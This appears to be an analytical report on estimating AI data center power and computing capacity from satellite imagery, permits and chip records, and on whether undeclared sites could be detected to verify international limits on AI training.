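The first term is the average delay if the search continued until it found every plant. The second term, which is subtracted, accounts for long delays missing from the record because they have not ended yet. With a 10 percent chance of detection each year, outsiders would have found 88 percent of the plants, after an average of 7.2 years. Halving the chance to 5 percent would have cut the share found to 64 percent but lengthened the average delay among the plants found by only 1.6 years, to 8.8.

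The delays in the table average about seven years, but five cases ranging from one year to 16 are too few and too varied to tell which of these two possibilities is right. Both also depend on every plant having some chance of discovery. If a few plants have almost none, the delays at the others give no information about them.

Comparing two overlapping lists, as with the brick kilns in Bangladesh, would not solve the problem either, because satellite searches for nuclear plants often begin with a tip from another source. The search at Al Kibar began with reports about North Korean contacts. Israel had also reportedly reviewed its intelligence after failing to notice Libya's secret nuclear purchases. A plant that no source has reported is more likely to be missing from both lists.

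The public record could also understate what satellites achieve. An intelligence agency that identifies a plant from images alone may keep the discovery secret, while leaks and defectors attract publicity. Some governments may have decided against building a plant because they expected satellites to reveal it.

The Iraqi case is less affected by this bias because the war and the inspections exposed sites that outsiders had not identified. Before the inspections, agencies had missed the electromagnetic work at Tuwaitha, misidentified Tarmiya and failed to recognize Rashdiya's purpose. This poor result comes from only one country and from the satellites of 1991. Today's commercial satellites would show those buildings in much finer detail, but analysts had already seen a building at Tarmiya and were wrong about what Iraq would put in it.

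## What imagery reveals about a known AI data center

Analysts can guess what is inside an AI data center better than they could at Tarmiya. Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which cooling equipment has to remove from the building. If analysts work out how much heat the equipment can remove, they can estimate how much power the computers draw, and from that how much computing they can do.

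Epoch AI publishes its full method, including its mistakes, so outsiders can check each step, whereas SemiAnalysis does not publish its industry model.

### Finding the site and dating the work

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers learn of sites more often from text than from images. Their sources include company announcements, news reports, databases and social media posts. For example, they learned of Amazon data centers in Mississippi from the New York Times. They then only had to search images of one county, Madison, where they found a large area of freshly cleared land. They compared the buildings on it with an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana.

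Older Sentinel-2 images show when land clearing began and when each building got its roof. To examine the equipment, the researchers buy images with pixels of 30 cm or less.

The combination of cooling units, backup generators and a substation distinguishes an AI data center from a warehouse or factory. The cooling units are boxes with fans on top, placed on the roof or around the building. The generators are plainer boxes in a row along the building's sides. In the US, the substation is usually an open gray slab covered in electrical equipment, while in China it is often inside its own building, with cables coming out.

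Air quality permits can confirm some of this. US operators normally need one because diesel generators pollute the air, and it lists the number of generators and the power of each. Some operators install enough backup for the whole data center, but the largest AI sites increasingly have much less, so an estimate of a site's power capacity based on its generators alone may be too low.

### From fans to megawatts

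Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, explained in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the team concentrates on cooling because it often has little other information about power. The researchers derived their cooling model from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. For each type of unit, the model estimates how much heat the unit can remove from features such as the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor area. Two formulas convert the result to electricity:

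IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling and other overhead. The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the facility's total power capacity divided by its IT power capacity. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better evidence.

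One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m across. The model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan. A permit for the site provides a check, because it gives the towers' nominal water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. By industry convention, 3 gallons per minute correspond to 4,396 watts of cooling:

144,480 / 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW

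The two figures differ by less than 1 percent. Total cooling capacity lies between IT power and total facility power, so with a peak PUE of 1.2 the building's IT power should be between about 175 and 210 MW. If Google installed one of the seven towers as a spare, which would look the same as the others from above, the range drops to 150 to 180 MW.

Small errors in measuring the fans also affect the cooling estimate. At 30 cm per pixel, a 5.5 m fan is about 18 pixels across. Measuring it one pixel too wide gives a diameter of 5.8 m and an area 11 percent too large. If the cooling estimate is proportional to fan area, it will also be about 11 percent too high.

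### How wrong the power estimate can be

Product specifications suggest that a unit's actual cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. At the two sites where it obtained the true cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly perfect. Where it had another reference, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, its estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of the reference value. Epoch AI thinks that 80 percent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If it estimates 100 MW, the true figure should be between 71 and 140 MW four times out of five.

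However, the largest error was greater before the researchers adjusted the model using the same reference data. The model's agreement with the reference sites is therefore weaker evidence that it will work on a new one. A stricter test would leave the model unchanged and compare its estimates with figures that operators release later.

The model's estimate can be far off if an analyst misidentifies the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts (GW). They caught the error because that figure was unrealistic for a building of that size, but they might have missed a mistake that raised the estimate by only 50 percent.

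For now, a building with no visible fans to count could still be a large AI data center. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as operators pack more power into each building.

The researchers reduce these risks by collecting several kinds of evidence. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, they used six sources, including direct reports of power capacity and their own cooling and chip models. These gave between 139 and 190 MW of total power per building, and the researchers settled on 147 MW.

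### From megawatts to chips

The next step is to divide the power by what each chip needs:

number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead accounts for the ordinary processors, memory and networking in the same server. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers the computing equipment outside the AI servers. For chips that Nvidia did not make, the researchers use a combined factor of 1.74. They then express the total as H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip:

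H100-equivalents = number of chips × operations per second per chip / (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The last number is the H100's theoretical maximum rate for 8-bit calculations, the format that Epoch AI believes most leading training runs use.

Suppose the Omaha building has 190 MW of IT power and its chips draw 1,000 watts each. With the 1.74 factor, it holds about 109,000 chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, the building has the capacity of about 221,000 H100s. If Google had instead used chips that draw the same power but are half as fast, the capacity would be about 110,000 H100s, and the fans would look the same.

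The researchers usually choose the chip type from their estimates of which company owned which chips at the time, assuming that chips go into service about three months after their sale. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* shows how much the choice of chip type matters. It puts the whole site at 237 MW and 199,000 H100-equivalents now, and projects 395 MW and 904,000 H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2028. Power would rise by two-thirds while computing capacity rose to four and a half times its current level, so an observer who tracked only the cooling equipment would miss most of the growth in computing capacity.

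### Colossus and its substations

The Federation of American Scientists study applied the same approach to xAI's first Colossus data center in Memphis, which uses both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. Epoch AI's estimates for the site range from about 200 to 500 MW. That range includes the published expected capacity of 300 MW, but this is an easy test to pass because the top of the range is two and a half times the bottom.

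The reported count of 200,000 chips at the site gives a second check. If all were H100s, which draw up to 700 watts each, the 1.74 factor would give about 244 MW of IT power, and a peak PUE of 1.4 would bring the total to 341 MW. This estimate is rough because xAI used a mixture of chips, but it suggests that the middle of the range is more likely than either end.

The substations allowed a more precise estimate. In July 2024, the city's utility marked two on a satellite image, one supplying 8 MW and a planned one with a capacity of 150 MW. An image from October 2025 shows a third substation, about the same size as the 150 MW one. The analyst inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW. This agrees with the utility's announcement in May 2025 that xAI had requested another 150 MW, for a total of 300 MW.

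This was a good inference, but the analyst had a labeled substation beside the unlabeled one, and the utility had already announced the answer. The 300 MW figure also covers only grid power, so it excludes any power from the site's gas turbines.

### A disputed milestone at Ajman

Before an operator installs cooling equipment, images can still show whether construction is on schedule. Khazna announced that its Ajman data center would have 20 halls of 5 MW each. On 21 April 2025, it said the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations and bare ground toward the east.

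That image alone does not refute an announcement made 18 days later, although finishing the foundations and the frame in that time would have been remarkably fast. Later images are stronger evidence against it. They show builders still covering the dark foundation layer in late May and June, probably with concrete slabs, and the metal supports above it only nearing completion in August. The Federation of American Scientists analyst concedes that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but if it meant those supports, its announcement was about four months early.

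The images also made Khazna's opening date look unlikely. In October 2024, the company said the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025, although most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. Its April update gave a completion date of December 2026 for the first phase, 26 months after the original announcement. The roof was well advanced by November 2025. For a government trying to predict when chips will go into service, dating the construction independently may be more useful than estimating power precisely.

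### Signs that the machines are on

A finished building may still be empty, but imagery can show signs that it is operating. Images of Meta's Eagle Mountain site in Utah showed colored motion artifacts on many of the fans and cars parked at the entrances of Buildings 1 and 2. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* describes these as strong evidence that both buildings were running, and estimates their capacity at 133 MW of IT power and 151,000 H100-equivalents.

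Spinning fan blades leave colored fringes in many satellite images because the cameras record red, green and blue light at slightly different moments. The blades are in a different position in each of the three pictures, so they don't line up when a computer combines them. Roofs and stationary fans do line up, so they keep their normal color.

Turning cooling fans are better evidence that a data center is operating than parked cars, because contractors also drive to unfinished buildings. But contractors run the cooling system to test it before the servers arrive, so turning fans do not prove that the computers are on. A fan may also be still at an operating data center because the day is cold or the unit is a spare. According to the Federation of American Scientists study, analysts cannot determine a fan's speed from an image, so they cannot estimate how heavily the data center is being used.

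If a series of images shows the fans spinning on most warm days, a brief test is an unlikely explanation. Epoch AI also sometimes uses drone video and thermal images to establish whether a site is operating. Collecting them requires permission, or at least an opportunity, to fly nearby.

### Huawei's campus at Horinger

Most of the sites discussed so far are in the United States, where permits and utility announcements supplement imagery. Huawei's data center campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, China, is a harder case. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists Ben Cottier's report on it, dated 6 November 2026. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) is a condensed version published six days later.

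The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. In August 2026, one building in the North zone had three cooling towers and a few small chillers on its roof, and another had no visible cooling. Buildings in the South and West zones had many more cooling units. AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in the same space as average servers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that the North zone was unlikely to hold powerful AI chips and excluded it. A capacity estimate based on floor area would have included all three zones.

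Four buildings remained, with an estimated 286 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives the dates on which each went into service:

| Date | Building and evidence | Total IT power | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Building 1: structure complete, fans turning | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | Building 4: structure complete, fans turning, cars parked | 87 MW | 41,000 |
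| August 2026 | Building 5: structure complete, fans turning | 170 MW | 81,000 |
| December 2026 | Building 2: estimate from a local government notice | 216 MW | 104,000 |
| February 2028 | Building 6: estimate from earlier construction times | 351 MW | 141,000 |

In an image from March 2026, water vapor hung over some of Building 1's cooling towers, a sign that the building was still running. Building 4 already had cooling towers, but there was no vapor above them and a crane still stood over the building, so the researchers did not yet count it.

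The cooling model puts the first four buildings at 286 MW in total, but the table lists 216 MW because the researchers adjusted for empty racks. Racks in the Horinger New Area, the district around the campus, are reportedly about 76 percent full, so they multiplied each building's capacity by that share. They could not see whether Huawei's own racks were fuller or emptier than the district's average.

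Cottier and Bye estimated that the three operating buildings hold about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. They based the mix on Huawei's estimated chip sales, assuming a four-month lag before chips go into service. Each 910C has about 0.76 times the performance of an H100, so the 910Cs provide about 80,000 of the 81,000 H100-equivalents.

The 90 percent confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, roughly a factor of two in either direction. The power estimate accounts for only part of that range. It is within a factor of 1.4 in 80 percent of cases, which implies a factor of about 1.5 in 90 percent if its errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. More of the uncertainty comes from the later steps, where analysts estimate what is in the racks.

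### Checking Horinger against other records

Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that the researchers compared their cooling-based estimate of 286 MW with figures for the substation (304 MW) and the backup generators (230 MW). The substation also has to power the cooling, so if 304 MW is its full capacity, a peak PUE of 1.2 would leave about 250 MW for the computers. All of these figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the cooling estimate, which is good agreement for a site with few public documents.

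Official figures for the surrounding district offer another check, but the result is less certain. ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería* (2026) reports that the Horinger New Area has 62 data center projects in various phases and 146,000 petaflops of installed AI computing (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second). Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's campus alone has the equivalent of 160,000 petaflops in 8-bit calculations, more than the official total for the whole district.

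This may only reflect different units. Chips of this kind are about half as fast in 16-bit calculations as in 8-bit ones, so if the official total is for 16-bit calculations, Huawei's campus would account for about 80,000 petaflops, a plausible 55 percent of the total. If the official total is also for 8-bit calculations, either the estimate is too high or the official figure is incomplete or out of date.

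Cottier and Bye also estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026. Horinger would have used 11 percent of these, so Huawei could have supplied the chips, but the estimate does not show that it sent them there.

Even with its uncertainty, the estimate shows that Horinger has far less computing capacity than Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center. Cottier and Bye put Horinger at 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity, and the ends of their interval would correspond to about 3 and 12 percent, leaving aside uncertainty about Colossus 2 itself. The estimate would be much less useful for checking whether a site had exceeded an agreed limit of, say, 100,000 H100-equivalents, because the interval extends well to either side of that limit.

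Horinger was also an easier test than a secret site would be. Huawei had announced it, officials had held a groundbreaking ceremony, and the local government had published a notice that Building 2 had passed its completion checks.

### Which chips, and whose

| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Eagle Mountain | 133 MW | 151,000 | 1,140 |
| Google Omaha | 237 MW | 199,000 | 840 |
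| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | 221 MW | 123,000 | 560 |
| Huawei Horinger | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 |

On these estimates, Eagle Mountain gets 2.4 times as much computing from each megawatt as Horinger. The difference comes from the chips the researchers believe each site contains, which no satellite has photographed. If Huawei had secretly obtained many Nvidia chips for Horinger, the estimate of the site's computing could be far too low without any visible discrepancy in the cooling equipment.

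A site's owner or user can be just as uncertain. The third site in the table, also in Inner Mongolia, belongs to the Chinese data center company VNET. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* lists its chips as "possibly owned and used by ByteDance", the company behind TikTok. Google clearly owns the Omaha site, but Epoch AI marks Google DeepMind as a speculative user. AI companies often rent computers from cloud companies under secret contracts, and several customers may share one building.

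Images also cannot show how much of the time the chips are working. Two neighboring buildings with the same fans and chips could be doing very different amounts of work. The technology company Tencent estimated that data centers in China used less than 30 percent of their AI chips' capacity on average, according to Chinese press reports cited by ABC Color. This figure is separate from the share of racks that are full, since a full rack can sit idle. Xiao Liangpeng, who runs a computing company with servers at Horinger, said that his firm avoids idle equipment by installing only what customers have ordered, plus 10 percent for peaks in demand.

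Utilization matters most to anyone estimating the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. At their theoretical maximum, 81,000 H100-equivalents would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. Training at 40 percent of that maximum would reduce the total to 5 × 10²⁶. The site would look the same in the images if it spent the whole period answering users' questions and did no training.

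### Training, serving users or mining cryptocurrency

Epoch AI uses the term "AI data center" for buildings with specialized AI hardware, whether their users experiment on models, train them or run them for customers. Huawei's documents indicate that the Horinger campus has servers designed mainly for training and running large models, so the site could be used for either or both.

When a site's purpose is known, somebody has usually disclosed it. VNET itself has described the Ulanqab campus as handling work related to training. TechNode (2026), citing people familiar with the plan, reported that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data center in Inner Mongolia to run its models for users, not to train them. DeepSeek could later change that plan without changing the building.

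A bitcoin mine can also have large substations and rows of fans. Backup generators may help to distinguish an AI data center from a mine, because a mine that loses power loses only the coins it would have earned during the outage, so its owner has less reason to pay for backup. But this clue is weakening as large AI data centers install less backup power. A mining company can also convert its site to AI, and new cooling equipment might reveal the change if the old equipment was inadequate.

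### Who could observe training from its power use

Training uses electricity differently from other work. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, then pause to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls together. Chips that serve users mostly respond to separate requests, so their fluctuations tend to cancel out.

Suppose a 200 MW data center has 10,000 identical servers, and each one's power use typically varies by 20 percent around its average. If the servers vary independently, the variation of the total is smaller by the square root of their number:

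20% / √10,000 = 0.2%

If the servers' power use varies independently, the data center's total varies by about 0.4 MW. If all the servers' power use rises and falls together, the total varies by the full 20 percent, or 40 MW. Real data centers fall between these extremes, partly because serving a large model also requires groups of chips to work together.

Keel Infra, an industry newsletter, reports that training clusters can push power demand as much as 50 percent above design capacity for a fraction of a second. Satellites are poorly suited to detecting these surges because each image captures a single moment. Even a thermal image that revealed the average load would not show them, because the metal and water in the cooling system warm and cool too slowly.

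The operator can measure the swings directly, and so can a utility if its substation meter records fast enough. A meter that stores only 15-minute averages would miss them. On-site batteries or generators could also smooth the demand before it reaches the grid. Someone measuring voltage elsewhere on the local network might notice a disturbance, but would have trouble tracing it to a single customer.

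Even fast measurements would be difficult to interpret. According to the same newsletter, the body that oversees the reliability of North America's electricity grids reviewed more than 33 GW of operating data centers and found that about three-quarters of the models of their power use could not adequately represent rapid changes. A grid operator that cannot predict a data center's demand is not yet well placed to infer what the computers there are doing. Identifying training from power measurements therefore requires both access to the meter and records from sites with known workloads. Where the state controls the grid, foreign observers would need its cooperation to get either.

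### Heim and Pilz's objection

In late 2024, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists study's summary of their argument, the number, type and power consumption of chips are hard to determine from images. In the study's view, images can still verify construction and visible equipment and support broad estimates of capacity.

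The study recommends using imagery to check construction milestones rather than to measure computing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) is more optimistic. It argues that the huge chillers of a large AI data center are hard to hide, and that researchers can estimate capacity "within surprisingly narrow margins" by combining images with permits and hardware specifications.

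The evidence since 2024 favors Epoch AI on power capacity. Its estimates for Omaha and Abilene agree well with other records, and those for Horinger agree reasonably well even though the researchers had fewer documents. Heim and Pilz's doubt about power consumption is harder to answer, because a turning fan shows that cooling is on but not how many megawatts the servers are using.

The estimated number of chips at Horinger depended on the chip type, which came from sales estimates, and the rack occupancy, which came from a local statistic. If those outside records were missing or false, better images would do little to correct the result.

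The Federation of American Scientists study is not an independent assessment of this dispute, because its author had worked on Epoch AI's data center project.

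## Whether an undeclared AI data center can be found

Heim and Pilz's dispute with Epoch AI concerns data centers whose addresses are public. A search for an undeclared one starts with all the buildings in a country, nearly all of which are used for something else. The search can fail by missing the site or by flagging more ordinary buildings than anyone can check.

### Searching a million buildings

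A hypothetical country has a million buildings large enough to hold an AI data center, and ten of them secretly do. A program examines an image of every building, recognizes 90 percent of the data centers and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other buildings. It flags nine hidden data centers and about 10,000 other buildings, so only about one flag in 1,100 is correct.

share of flags that are right = d × H / (d × H + f × B)

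Here d is the probability of detection, H is the number of hidden sites, f is the false-positive rate and B is the number of ordinary buildings. Raising d hardly helps, because even perfect detection would add only one more data center to a list of 10,000 flagged buildings. For half the flagged buildings to be hidden data centers, f would have to fall from 1 percent to about nine in a million.

A government could afford the images. At $15 per square kilometer, the lowest price in the Federation of American Scientists study, one pass over a million square kilometers (about the area of Egypt) would cost $15 million. Reviewing every flagged building is also feasible. At ten minutes each, 10,000 buildings would take one analyst about 1,700 hours, or roughly a year.

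The difficulty is ordinary buildings that still look like data centers after an analyst has examined them. If these are 1 percent of the false positives, 100 of them remain alongside the nine real sites, and telling them apart requires a visit or other evidence. The New START treaty provided for 18 on-site inspections a year (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*). At that rate, inspectors would need about six years to visit the remaining 109 buildings. Without the analyst's check, visiting every flagged building would take more than 500 years.

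### Clymer's classifier

In 2025 Joshua Clymer published *Data Center Classifier*, a program for recognizing data centers. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use its results to estimate the smallest data center that satellites can find. In its test, the program recognized every data center above 10 MW and missed all four below 10 MW, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The notes on the test data describe the smallest as a small university cluster.

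How much a perfect score above 10 MW is worth depends on the number of sites. If the program misses a share m of such sites, the chance that it finds all n in a test is

(1 − m)ⁿ

Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score. It is approximately 3/n.

| Sites in the test, all found | The miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
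| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many sites above 10 MW the test included, so it is unclear which row applies. They also give no false-positive rate. Without one, the result is little evidence of how the program would perform in a search, because a program that flagged every building on Earth would also have found all the large data centers.

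Proving that a program is good enough would also be hard. To be confident that its false-positive rate is below nine in a million, someone would have to run it on about 330,000 ordinary buildings without an error.

The results for small sites are also limited, because four misses out of four are compatible with a true detection rate of up to 53 percent. The 10 MW threshold is a round number near the top of a gap in the data. The test included no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program may start to fail anywhere in that range or a little above it.

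All these calculations assume the test sites are a random sample of the sites a search would need to find. But known data centers are those that somebody disclosed or discovered, and an undeclared one may look different.

### What remains visible as sites get smaller

Koopmanschap and Barten support the 10 MW figure with a second argument, based on cooling equipment. They compare sites of different sizes, assuming about 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent, and use US government surveys to estimate how many ordinary commercial buildings have similar equipment.

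| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Ordinary US commercial buildings with similar equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Large groups of cooling towers or chillers | No survey figure, but probably very few |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | An array of cooling towers, or a large water-cooled chiller plant | 3% of buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, as do 43% of larger ones |
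| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or the ground | 3% have central chillers, including many hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small condensers beside a 12 m container | 43% have packaged air conditioning of this kind |

The most useful clue to a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents is cooling equipment that would usually serve a much larger building than the roughly 2,000 square meters the computers need. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the chillers look like those of a supermarket. At 100, the computers fit in a container that looks from outside like any other air-conditioned space. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents are still mostly detectable and that detection becomes much harder below that size.

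The survey figures support this conclusion less well than they seem to. If 3 percent of smaller commercial buildings have a cooling tower, a country with a million such buildings has 30,000 with towers. A program that flagged every one would return three times as many false positives as the program in the first example. To do better, it would have to pick out cooling arrays that are far too large for their buildings. Judging how well that would work requires knowing how many small buildings have 10 MW of cooling, and that number is not in the surveys that Koopmanschap and Barten cite.

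A building of 2,000 square meters fills 20 Sentinel-2 pixels, enough to show that it exists. Examining its cooling equipment takes much sharper images, ideally with pixels of 30 cm or less, and these are expensive to collect everywhere.

Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10 MW figure rests on a single analysis, that researchers might find smaller sites with more effort, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than they publish. The figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

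A program that identifies data centers by their cooling equipment might miss some large sites even if nobody is hiding them. Amazon's standard data centers, for example, have no obvious fans outside.

Thermal imaging is unlikely to solve the detection problem. Wasil and colleagues call infrared imaging particularly promising because computers give off heat that is hard to mask, and suggest that it could reveal a large site even when the building is hidden from view. Two years later, the Tokyo study found almost no night-time warming over working data centers. A sharper thermal camera could still help confirm that equipment at a suspected site is warm.

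### What a 10 MW site could train

Whether it matters that satellites miss small sites depends on what those sites could do. An H100 performs about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in the 16-bit format, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that. In one day, 10,000 of them would perform

10,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP

The chips would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month and 10²⁷ in about eight years. They are twice as fast in the 8-bit format, which Epoch AI uses for its H100-equivalents, so both times would halve at the same utilization.

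The assumed power per chip matters less. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate that a data center with 5,000 H100s uses about 6 MW, or 1.2 kW per chip. At that rate, a 10 MW site would hold about 8,300 H100s, and the one-month estimate would rise to five weeks.

Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposed agreements from 2025 that set limits in FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* sets the limit at 10²⁵, while *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* set it at 10²⁷. The next table shows how long hidden sites of different sizes would take to reach each limit at the 16-bit rate.

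| Limit on a training run | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 10 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 80 years | 8 years | 10 months |

A search that found every site above 10 MW would help greatly in enforcing the highest limit. Finishing a run of 10²⁷ FLOP within a year would take about 80,000 H100s, which would draw at least 80 MW if housed at a single site. The same search would be nearly useless for enforcing the lowest limit, because a 1 MW site could exceed it in a month.

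Two of the proposals also limit a facility's processing speed, *Keep the Future Human* to 10²⁰ operations per second and *A Narrow Path* to 10¹⁹. At 16-bit precision, these limits correspond to about 100,000 and 10,000 H100s. Satellites have a fair chance of finding a facility that violates the first limit, but detection becomes doubtful at around the size of the second. Both proposals would also require licenses for much smaller facilities, of about 1,000 and 100 H100s respectively. The agreement with the lowest training limit would require monitoring of any group of more than about 16 H100s. Satellites could not be used to enforce rules for facilities this small.

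The comparison also changes over time, because the detection threshold is measured in megawatts while the danger depends on what a model can do. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year, and that chips perform about 1.6 times as many operations per watt each year. If both trends continued for two years, a 10 MW site with new chips could take about four months, instead of eight years, to train a model as capable as one that requires 10²⁷ FLOP today. With its original chips, it would need about 11 months. These estimates date from 2024 and the trends may not last, but even much slower progress would make small sites more important.

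### Several small sites instead of one

Developers can also train one model across several data centers. Scher and Thiergart note that Google did this for its early Gemini models, and they expect training across widely separated sites to become practical for governments, with some loss of efficiency. In their example, 100,000 H100s are spread over 20 sites, each drawing about 6 MW, as much electricity as roughly 5,500 US homes. They consider that too small to be a useful clue in a search.

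But searchers would then have 20 chances to find something. If they have a probability q of finding each site, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − q)²⁰

This comes to 88 percent if the chance for each site is 10 percent, and 18 percent if it is 1 percent. A search program that rarely recognizes a small data center might still expose a large network of them. One discovery could also help analysts recognize the others, as the resemblance between Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat did in Iraq.

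Assuming independence is generous, because if all 20 sites use the same kind of building and the program misses that kind, it will miss them all. A government that has agreed not to carry out large training runs may also keep some small data centers openly, for ordinary work. In that case, finding one would not prove that the government had broken the agreement unless inspectors could see what the chips were doing.

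Underground and underwater sites are probably easiest to detect during construction. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), satellite imagery is likely to be good at tracking the construction of an underwater data center, but much less able to find a finished one. Images of an underground site can show the entrances and the work around them, as at Fordow. Koopmanschap and Barten mention that seismic sensors can detect activity below ground, but only if someone places them near a site already under suspicion.

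### How much AI computing researchers have located

Epoch AI has made the most ambitious public attempt to map AI data centers. It estimates that its database covered 46 percent of the world's deployed AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent. A figure of 15 percent from late 2025 still circulates, and it is also the share Epoch AI had located, not the share it was missing. 404 Media quoted the institute as saying that its mapped sites held 15 percent of the AI computing delivered by November 2025, and Koopmanschap and Barten use the number in the same sense.

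The database now contains 96 sites with 15.1 GW of IT power. If the computing that Epoch AI has not located is about as power-efficient, it uses roughly 18 GW (4 to 35 GW across the confidence interval), and 18 GW would be enough for 1,800 sites of 10 MW each.

Most of that missing capacity is probably lawful, and its owners may not have tried to hide it. Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first, sets a higher threshold for including US sites than foreign ones, and mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. It also warns that many sites below 100 MW could together account for a significant share of AI computing. The average site in the database has about 157 MW, about 16 times the size at which Clymer's program may start to fail.

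Epoch AI usually reads about a site before looking for it in images, so the 46 percent figure also isn't a success rate for satellites. It has found some sites by accident. Its researchers came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for one of Meta's data centers in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, though anyone interested in data centers would look there.

World totals are also far too imprecise to reveal one hidden site. At about 1,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt, the sites in the database hold around 15 million H100-equivalents, which implies a world total of about 33 million. A hidden site with 10,000 would be 0.03 percent of that total, but the share of the total that the database covers is uncertain by tens of percentage points.

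### Counting chips instead of buildings

Because small sites are hard to recognize, Scher and Thiergart recommend concentrating on the chips. Fewer than 20 factories make AI processors, so inspectors could register each chip as it leaves the factory and later check that it is where its owner says it is. Inspectors who start with data centers would also spend much of their time on irrelevant buildings, because more than 80 percent of data center power in 2024 went to non-AI work. Some of those buildings run classified government networks, which a state would be reluctant to open to foreigners.

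A register of chips replaces the search of a million buildings with a sampling problem. Suppose that a country has a million registered chips and has secretly moved 10,000 of them. Each random check has a 1 percent chance of landing on a missing chip, so the chance that 300 checks expose at least one is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

If the country has moved only 1,000 chips, inspectors need about 3,000 checks for the same confidence. A missing chip is a sign that there may be a hidden site to look for, but it does not show where the site is.

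Owners also throw away chips that fail, so they could pass off a diverted chip as a broken one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking random samples of chips from manufacture until their destruction, which would make this harder.

This method works only for chips in the register, and the industry has already sold millions of unregistered chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China without naming a company, and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further research could trace many of these too, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for.

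They treat that million as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. That bound is still very high, since Colossus 2 has the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s. It could also be too low, because a chip's location can be unknown even when its owner is known. Epoch AI had traced 78 percent of the chips to an owner but located only 15 percent. A government could place chips in an undeclared building even if the company that bought them were known.

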